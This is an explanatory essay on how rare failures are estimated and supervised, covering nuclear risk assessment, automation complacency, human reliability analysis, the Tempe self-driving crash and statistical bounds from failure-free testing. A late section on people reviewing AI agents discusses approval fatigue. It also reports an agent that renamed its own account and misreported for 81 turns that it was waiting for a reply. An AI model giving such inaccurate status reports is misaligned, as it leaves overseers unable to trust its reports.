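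The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, defended the estimate. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study was probably too pessimistic, and if it was too optimistic, it was by less than a factor of four. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, also thought that the study might have overestimated early deaths. But they agreed with the critics that the probability of those deaths was more uncertain than the study had stated, and widened the uncertainty from a factor of 5 to a factor of 20.

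### Calculated rates and the world record

The world's reactors have since had enough accidents for a rough check. The result depends on which accidents and which reactors one counts. The table combines Raju's figures with others that Siu and colleagues collected:

| What the analysts counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core accidents in power reactors, including experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
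| Significant melting of fuel in commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with the three Fukushima reactors as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Only accidents at the top of the international severity scale | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Core damage in American water-cooled reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |

For comparison, Siu and colleagues gathered recent calculations of the rate of core damage, a somewhat broader term than core melt, for 61 American reactors. The rates ranged from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year and averaged about 1 in 20,000, which is also the WASH-1400 figure. The observed rates in the table are five to fifteen times higher than that average.

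The American record alone does not show that the calculations are wrong. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in 3,840 reactor-years is 0.19, and the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent. The worldwide record is harder to explain, because at the same rate the expected number in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.76, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 7,000.

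Siu and colleagues object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Calculated rates differ more than tenfold among American plants alone, and Chernobyl had a very different design from any of them. Owners have also made many improvements after accidents and risk assessments. These are good reasons not to apply the world average to a particular American plant today, but the evidence that plants differ comes partly from calculated rates, whose accuracy is itself in question.

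Raju mainly disputes the much lower rates that manufacturers quote for new designs. Areva calculated about 1 in 1.4 million per year for its EPR, and Westinghouse about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. If all the world's reactors had been as safe as the EPR figure implies, the expected number of core-damage accidents by the end of 2012 would be about 0.01. Raju counts eight, and concludes that the record rules out such low rates even if safety has improved exponentially. This is hardly in doubt for the older reactors that produced the record, but for a new design it still depends on how much improvement one assumes, and no company will run enough reactors of a new design to settle the question by counting accidents.

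A more recent paper, *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses calculated accident rates instead of observed accidents to compare Japanese and American pressurised water reactors of the same generation. It considers only accidents that begin with faults inside the plant while it is producing power, so differences in earthquake or tsunami risk do not affect the result. The average calculated rate was about 1 in 400,000 per year for the Japanese reactors and about 1 in 42,000 per year for the American ones.

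The safety equipment that Japanese owners added after Fukushima explains only part of this tenfold gap. In an earlier assessment, one major addition, a specialised safety facility, halved the calculated rate. Narukawa and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to Japanese analysts' use of lower failure rates for several important components, including some pumps and emergency generators. They did not recalculate the results with American data, so they cannot say how much each factor contributes. They conclude that a low calculated rate is not a direct measure of a plant's safety.

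Estimates for individual components have a better record. Siu and colleagues report that NRC studies of operating experience generally agreed with the component failure rates used in the calculations. Even with accurate failure rates for pumps and valves, analysts can miscalculate the probability of an accident at the plant if they misjudge how failures combine or leave out some accidents.

### Accidents missing from the sum

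Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed anything that would significantly change the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues answered that no event tree or fault tree can be mathematically complete, and that analysts can only try to show that the omissions are small.

Later work found risks that earlier analyses had omitted. A French study found that the risk of core damage while a reactor is shut down or at low power could, under some conditions, be comparable to the risk at full power. Analysts developed detailed fire models only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. In a later assessment of five plants, the NRC listed failing seals on coolant pumps and dependencies between systems among the problems that WASH-1400 had recognised less well. Analysts also learned new ways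 to recover from an accident, so not every discovery raised the total estimated risk.

Omissions matter more as a plant gets safer. Suppose that corrosion will burst a pressure vessel at normal pressure once in 50,000 vessel-years, and that nobody has listed it. The calculated rate is 1.45 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1.65, so the omission makes little difference. The company then adds a second relief valve, with β = 0.1. The calculated rate falls ninefold, to 0.16 in 10,000. The true rate falls less than fivefold, to 0.36, because neither valve prevents bursts caused by corrosion. Corrosion now accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, and the calculation still omits it.

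Epstein similarly argues from experience as a risk analyst, in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, that once a well-run plant has dealt with the familiar problems, any accident it does have will probably involve a rare combination of circumstances for which the staff have no procedure. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) published a suggestion that plant teams judge how much harm an event could do before discussing how often it might happen. This makes it harder to dismiss a possible disaster early just because nobody has seen one.

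Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound, chiefly as a way to find and rank weaknesses. WASH-1400 had shown that small leaks, operators' errors and ordinary disturbances such as a loss of outside power contributed a great deal to the risk, although many engineers had worried more about a large pipe suddenly breaking. It also traced the largest contribution to the risk of core melt in one type of reactor to a problem with check valves, which let water flow only one way. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors.

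The ranking of accident causes can be correct even when the calculated total rate is badly wrong. If the relief valve on the pressure vessel fails 3 times in 100 instead of 1, the burst rate triples, but the shared sensor still causes a third of the bursts. The NRC makes use of this when an owner proposes to change a plant, by considering the difference between the calculated rates before and after the change as well as the total, because many errors affect both calculations equally and largely cancel out.

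This defence does not help someone who needs the total, for instance to decide whether a plant should run at all. F. von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that the method could establish with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. The ranking can be wrong too. If the operator misses half the alarms instead of one in ten, the shared sensor causes less than a tenth of the bursts, and the company would do better to find out why the operator misses so many.

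## How well people supervise automation that rarely fails

The controller on the pressure vessel jams about once in ten years, so an operator may hear a real alarm only three or four times in a career. The analysts assumed a 1 in 10 chance that the operator would miss an alarm. They cannot check that figure the way a workshop tests relief valves, because people who know about a test behave differently from people on an ordinary night shift. Psychologists have therefore used laboratory experiments to study how well people notice rare events, and engineers have developed methods for estimating the chance of human error from the features of a task.

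### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers often regard people as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the automation and takes over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may overcorrect like a beginner and struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own last adjustment.

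Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom lessons without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running them by hand, and that their successors would never get that chance.

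Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what the plant is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over after an alarm has to act before learning what the plant is doing. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs to take unusual actions and use more skill than in normal operation.

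Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, no person can check those decisions as the computer makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

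Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. The job is also unpleasant because it is very boring yet carries great responsibility. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

Automation can make a plant safer overall even if the operator becomes worse at catching its failures. Suppose that a better controller jams once in a hundred years instead of once in ten, and that the operator, now out of practice, misses half the alarms instead of one in ten. The vessel's burst rate still falls from 1.45 to about 0.5 per 10,000 years, a factor of 2.8. A company that assumed the operator would still miss only one alarm in ten would have expected a factor of ten.

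Some of the clearest field evidence that skills fade comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software that points out growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. The doctors had also used the software for only a few months, which is a short time for a skill to fade.

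### Complacency in the laboratory

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of what they called automation-induced complacency. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulation kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteer was supposed to notice and correct. Its reliability was constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

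After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, compared with 82 per cent in the other group. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults under both conditions. The volunteers could evidently see the faults, but with other work to do they seem to have stopped checking a system that behaved predictably.

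Even the better automation in this experiment failed far more often than an industrial controller does. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came near the end of the session than near the beginning, and people with several tasks did worse than people with one simple task. This agrees with the earlier result, although half an hour is far shorter than ten years in a control room.

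French, Bedford and colleagues (2011) report in *Human Reliability Analysis* that signs of a problem at the THORP nuclear reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England were available for some months before staff discovered a leak in 2005. People at the plant believed the system was free of errors, so they misread or dismissed information that suggested otherwise. There had been earlier incidents there, including one in the same year.

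### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

Airport screeners and radiologists search image after image for something that most of the images do not contain. Psychologists can copy this task in a laboratory and control how rare the target is. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images somewhat like those on a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rarer.

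Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment in 2007 with a change. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 images for a tool, and half of them could press a key to reverse the answer they had just given. The table shows the percentage of targets that people missed:

| Images with a target | Wolfe and colleagues | Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Fleck and Mitroff, with corrections |
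|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% or 2% | 30% | 31% | 10% |

(The rarest targets appeared in 1 per cent of images in the 2005 experiment and 2 per cent in the later one.)

Wolfe and colleagues thought that people who keep answering "no" correctly begin to give up the search too soon. The corrections suggest that many people did see the tool, but only after they had pressed "no" out of habit. In the group that could correct their answers, misses still rose from 4 to 10 per cent as targets became rarer. With ten people in that group, the experiment was too small to show whether the rise was a real effect or due to chance.

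Habitual key presses are also unlikely to explain misses in slower work. Volunteers spent less than three seconds on an image, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study in which the frequency of disease made no significant difference to accuracy. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites studies in which doctors detected a smaller share of wrist fractures and of blood clots in the lungs when these were rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss targets more often when they are rare. It also reports that the effect persisted when experimenters made people wait before answering, so hasty key presses cannot be the whole cause.

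A newer explanation is that people stop thinking about the task. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of the images. After a quarter of the images, the experimenters asked whether the person had just been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets.

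People reported their own mind wandering, and may not always have noticed it. Mind wandering also made people slower to answer "no", so it does not explain why people searching for rare targets answer "no" faster. Some of them are probably hurrying while others daydream, and the two problems would need different remedies.

Targets in real work are often much rarer than 1 in 100. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of this gap may come from unfamiliarity, because players had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. We cannot simply apply the game's miss rates to the pressure vessel, which has an audible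 alarm. But the results suggest that a miss rate of 0.1 is optimistic for an operator who has to spot a rare fault by eye.

### Why most alarms are false

A loud alarm does not depend on anyone watching a screen, but the operator still has to believe it. Suppose that 1 check in 10,000 finds the plant in a dangerous state. The alarm catches 99 per cent of the dangerous states and also goes off by mistake in 1 per cent of the safe ones. In a million checks, this gives:

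| State of the plant | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (100 checks) | 99 | 1 |
| Safe (999,900 checks) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The alarm sounds 10,098 times, and 99 of those alarms, just under 1 per cent, are real. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right about 99 times out of 100, and would learn from experience that ignoring alarms is harmless.

Making the alarm more sensitive would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous states, that share would be only about 1 per cent, because safe checks are so numerous that they produce nearly all the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

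The designers could also add a second, equally good alarm and tell the operator to act only when both sound. If the two alarms erred independently, they would sound together for 98 dangerous states and 100 safe ones, so about half of the joint alarms would be real. This arrangement would miss one more danger in every hundred than a single alarm does. If the two alarms shared a sensor, most of the benefit would be lost.

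Pilots also have to decide whom to believe. In July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were on a collision course near Lake Constance in Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave one crew conflicting instructions within moments of each other. The crew followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. Feary and Roth report that ten years later, studies found that pilots might still follow a controller rather than the automatic system, depending on the circumstances. This was sometimes the appropriate choice, but nobody knows how often.

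### From a task to an error probability

Analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely operators are to make an error and how likely they are to rescue the situation afterwards. Early methods grew out of American nuclear risk assessments. They split a job into steps, gave each step a probability of error and treated the person as another component of the system.

SPAR-H, a method developed by the Idaho National Laboratory for the NRC, is short enough to follow by hand. The analyst first classifies the task as a diagnosis, which starts with an error probability of 0.01, or an action, which starts with 0.001. The analyst then rates eight conditions: the time available, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and the organisation of the work. Each rating has a fixed multiplier.

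Working out that the pressure alarm is real is a diagnosis. If the displays are poor, the multiplier is 10. With everything else normal, the estimate is

0.01 × 10 = 0.1,

which is the figure in the original calculation. (Pressing the button to shut the feed is an action, but this example leaves out its much smaller error probability.)

Suppose that another analyst agrees about the displays but also rates the stress as high, which has a multiplier of 2, and the situation as highly complex, which has a multiplier of 5. Together the three multipliers come to 100, and 0.01 × 100 would mean certain failure. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H uses a formula that keeps the result below 1:

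(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 0.50.

The vessel's burst rate then changes as follows:

- Stuck sensor: 0.1 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.00005
- Any other controller failure: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000475

The total rises from 1.45 to 5.25 in 10,000 per year. Two analysts looking at the same plant could disagree by a factor of more than three because they differ on two ratings.

The International HRA Empirical Study compared predictions of human error with the performance of 14 crews of reactor operators, who handled simulated emergencies at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Teams of analysts who had not seen the results predicted which tasks the crews would find difficult and how likely they were to fail. The predictions helped somewhat in telling hard tasks from easy ones, but different teams' failure probabilities for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. A later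 American study found large differences even between teams that used the same method.

Fourteen crews are also too few to check a small predicted probability of failure. If crews fail at a task 1 time in 100, there is an 87 per cent chance that all 14 will succeed. A prediction of 1 in 1,000 would then look as accurate as the correct prediction of 1 in 100.

French and colleagues have a more basic objection to calculations like these, that people can make barriers fail together. At Chernobyl, the operators had to finish an engineering experiment in a fixed time, and under that stress they undermined several barriers at once.

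SPAR-H has a rough rule for linked errors. Suppose two operators in the same room would each miss 1 alarm in 10 when working alone. If the analyst judges their dependence to be high, the chance that the second operator misses an alarm the first has missed is (1 + 0.1) / 2, or 0.55. Together they would then miss 5.5 alarms in 100, compared with 1 in 100 if their errors were independent.

French and colleagues add that most methods of human reliability analysis deal with simple, step-by-step tasks, although many serious failures begin with managers' decisions or with the response to an unexpected event. They think that the analysis can help designers find and reduce opportunities for error, but that regulators rely too much on its totals.

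### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact.

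Uber's engineers were concerned about false alarms, so they had programmed the car to wait one second at this point before reacting. When it sounded a warning, 0.2 seconds were left before impact. The employee had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme, looked up about a second before the crash, and braked after the impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive employee would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision of its test drivers as a contributing factor. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed the drivers but rarely checked the recordings. It had also arranged for Volvo's automatic emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving.

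Faded skills had little to do with this crash, since the test driver needed only to look at the road and brake. The crash also makes the laboratory result about people with a single task less reassuring. Those volunteers watched the gauges well during a short session with an experimenter nearby. The test driver also had only one official task, but had to do it alone in the car for whole shifts, and ended up watching something else.

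### Testing the remedies

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They argue that training, procedures and better design can add to the problem they are supposed to solve.

**Inserted test failures.** Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reports that it was a test. Airports mainly use the system to train screeners and to find those who need more training, but the extra targets might also help screeners notice real weapons.

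Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, a tenth of which contained a T. When the experimenters added 50 test images that contained a T, with feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no significant increase in false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets had also helped in earlier studies, but had made people report more targets that were not there.

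In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O. The benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the test images, so practice with one did little for the other. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more often at shapes that resembled the frequent test target, but did not examine more of each image.

Test alarms for high pressure might keep an operator alert to high pressure, but would do little to help them notice that the nitrogen supply to the next tank had failed. This seriously limits the value of test alarms for rare disasters. Bainbridge warned engineers not to make the automation itself fail more often as an exercise, because operators would stop trusting it.

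People can miss a larger share of threats when there are fewer of them, even if the threats are obvious. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* describes a video surveillance simulation in which people missed about 45 per cent of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25 per cent when there were 25. Most of the missed threats were obvious, such as someone brandishing a knife.

Adding a second person is an alternative to inserting tests, but studies disagree about whether it reduces the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people screen each image.

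Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly during every shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach them how a process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Instructors can also use simulators to surprise operators with faults that are rare in the plant.

Training designers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and for some known faults they do not know how the plant would behave. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The operators at Fukushima who ran sensors off car batteries needed this kind of skill. This skill is hard to assess because an examiner can score an operator much more easily on a familiar emergency than on an unforeseen one.

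**Attention monitoring.** Some cars check that the driver is ready to take over by measuring force on the steering wheel. Drivers can defeat this by hanging an object on the wheel, as *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* points out. Eye-tracking cameras are harder to fool. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) examines eye movements as signs that a supervisor has lost interest or become less alert.

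Tracking where people look does not necessarily make them search better. Becker and colleagues describe experiments in which an eye tracker showed participants the parts of an image they had not yet looked at. The participants searched no more thoroughly and missed just as many rare targets. A person can also look straight at a gauge while thinking about something else. Monitoring the driver might still have prevented the Tempe crash, since a camera can easily detect a driver who keeps looking down at a phone.

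The complacency experiments suggest giving supervisors fewer other tasks, but when people have too little work, their attention fades and they look for something else to do. In studies Bainbridge describes, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's answers.

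Changing supervisors often would shorten each person's watch. But each incoming supervisor has to learn what the system is doing, which took operators of manual plants up to half an hour.

### People reviewing AI agents

AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks, raise the same problems in an office. An agent may edit files, send messages or buy things, and it often asks its user for approval first. European law requires human oversight for AI systems in high-risk uses.

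Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities people need to do it. Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. People who leave a task to an agent lose practice at it or never learn it. Developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals might also reinforce bad work in later models.

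This position paper bases its argument on research by others, much of it about chatbots and older automation. The most direct evidence it cites is a study of experienced programmers supervising coding agents. The programmers tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time and are often right, so the finding does not establish how many dangerous actions supervisors miss.

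Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build pauses into the software and to help users regain an overview of what the agent has done. They want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their professional skills in use. The older research makes these proposals plausible, but similar remedies have failed in visual search, which is a reason to test them before relying on them.

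In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed people doing a related task. In each of four workshops, three experts in psychology or computer science checked the marks that an AI model had given to students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline answers or on the model's known weaknesses. The study covers only a few people and one task, and the analysis does not measure how many wrong marks they caught.

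In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the performance of the agents rather than their reviewers. They had an AI model read the complete records of 95 failed tasks. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the task. In 72 per cent of the failures, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it.

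One agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person who read the record would probably have noticed the mistake, but someone who saw only the repeated status message might have kept waiting too.

An attentive reviewer could therefore, in principle, have caught many of these errors. But Wang and colleagues did not study tasks that succeeded. If the records of many successful tasks contain similar signs of trouble, and failures are rare, most of the reviewer's alarms will be false, which would make the reviewing less useful.

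## What failure-free operation can prove

Engineers can also learn about a rare failure by running the system and counting its failures. For a high-consequence system, the count is usually zero. A company whose ten pressure vessels have run for 40 years without a burst has 400 failure-free vessel-years. A record of that length limits how high the burst rate can plausibly be.

### The rule of three

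Suppose that each vessel bursts at a constant rate λ (lambda) per year, independently of the others. The chance of no burst in T vessel-years is then e^(−λT), so the higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

e^(−λT) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives λT = 2.996, so the rate is very nearly

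λ = 3/T.

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/T after an exposure of T with no failures.

For the ten vessels, the bound is 3/400, or one burst in 133 vessel-years. The event tree gave a rate about fifty times lower, 1.45 bursts per 10,000 vessel-years. The clean record is consistent with that estimate but gives it little support, because vessels that burst once in 1,000 years on average would also have a 67 per cent chance of completing 400 vessel-years without a burst. The company would need 30,000 failure-free vessel-years to support a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take 3,000 years with its ten vessels or 30 years with 1,000 identical vessels across a whole country.

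The arithmetic is almost the same for a barrier. A relief valve that fails with probability p works n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. A workshop therefore needs about 300 tests without a failure to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that p is no higher than 0.01. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) has tables for common targets, which give 4.6 in place of 3 for 99 per cent confidence, so the workshop would then need about 460 tests.

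The 95 per cent means that if the rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the bound.

A system that meets its target can also fail the test. If vessels burst at exactly 1 in 10,000 per year, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one burst in 30,000 vessel-years. The vessels would have to be about four times safer than the target to have an even chance of a clean record over that time. After one burst, the bound rises from 3/T to about 4.7/T, and the company would need 47,000 vessel-years instead of 30,000 to show that the target is met.

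The rule is most useful when the target is modest. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in England, in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence showed it met this requirement. The engineers then reviewed the rest of the plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for a simpler backup system.

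Regulators accepted the lower figure based on how the developers had written and analysed the software. After the reactor was licensed, testers ran the software on a large set of realistic demands, and the results supported a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands with high confidence. Supporting that rate at 95 per cent confidence takes 3,000 failure-free tests. The plant as a whole could still be much safer than 1 in 1,000, but only if the two protection systems did not fail together, which the software tests did not cover.

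### Targets too strict to test

Airliners have to meet much stricter targets. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before it failed. They calculated how long testers would have to wait for the first failure:

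| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are average waits. The copies would have to run without failure for three times as long to support the target with 95 per cent confidence. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

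Developers usually fix the bugs they find and test again, so a program improves during testing. Butler and Finelli examined whether extrapolating from this improvement could replace the long test. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program had failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each bug is rarer than the last and takes longer to find, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

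They found an exception for programs that rarely act. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour flight. A program that acts once a day averages less than one chance in the same time, so it can meet the same reliability target with a much higher probability of failure per input. If testers can also run each test in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years for a program that acts once a day, and to 16 days for one that acts once a month.

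Testers might be able to cover many years of use in a short time for a pressure vessel's emergency shutdown program, since the vessel needs it perhaps once in ten years and a computer can simulate rising pressure quickly. But Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to test, and that someone has to check whether each answer was right. A simulated emergency also differs from a real one in ways the testers may not know about.

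Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in another 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They thought that engineers might build such a reliable system, but that nobody would know it was that reliable until people had used it for a very long time.

### Test-driving a car

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule of three to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance (cited in Strigini, 2021).

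This only compares the car's fatality rate with a bound. To estimate the rate itself to within 20 per cent, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 400 years "just silly". Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were instead asking whether test driving could show that a car was safe enough before companies sold it in large numbers.

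A large fleet gathers evidence quickly, and companies such as Waymo now have fleets big enough for analysts to compare their accident rates with those of human drivers. But by the time 100,000 cars are on the road, the public is already exposed to any faults they have. Strigini compared this with airliners. Most types turn out to have low accident rates, but a regulator has to decide in advance whether a new type is one of the few that will kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

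### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test record. By the time a test starts, engineers have also seen the system's drawings, calculated failure rates and worked with similar designs. Bayesian inference lets them combine this knowledge with the test results. They first assign a probability to each possible failure rate, based on what they already know. These probabilities are called the prior. Then they multiply each one by the chance that its failure rate would have produced the observed record, and rescale the products to add up to 1.

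Suppose that the company's analysts are 90 per cent sure of a burst rate of 1 in 10,000 but allow a 10 per cent chance that it is really 1 in 100. As in the earlier example with these numbers, the average is about 1 in 900. Experience can do a lot to reduce this kind of doubt. After 400 failure-free vessel-years, the analysts compare two chances. Vessels with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have had a 96 per cent chance of a clean record, and vessels with a rate of 1 in 100 only a 1.8 per cent chance. The probability of the bad case is now

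(0.1 × 0.018) / (0.1 × 0.018 + 0.9 × 0.96) = 0.002,

and the average burst rate falls from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 8,300. The same 400 vessel-years that could support only 1 in 133 by the rule of three have made the company's estimate nine times lower.

Most of that result comes from the analysts' prior, however. They allowed for only two rates, and a clean record easily tells those two apart. The next table shows what happens to a 10 per cent doubt when the bad case is less extreme:

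| Burst rate in the bad case | Chance of no burst in 400 vessel-years | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 7% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 92% | 9.6% |

Failure-free operation quickly rules out a terrible system, but it hardly distinguishes a good system from one that fails ten times as often. A clean record is almost certain at any rate well below one failure in the whole observed exposure, so it barely changes what analysts believe about which of those rates is the true one. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini used this reasoning to argue that the flying a new type of airliner does before certification adds almost no support to a claim of one accident in a billion hours. They also doubted that the other evidence could support such a claim.

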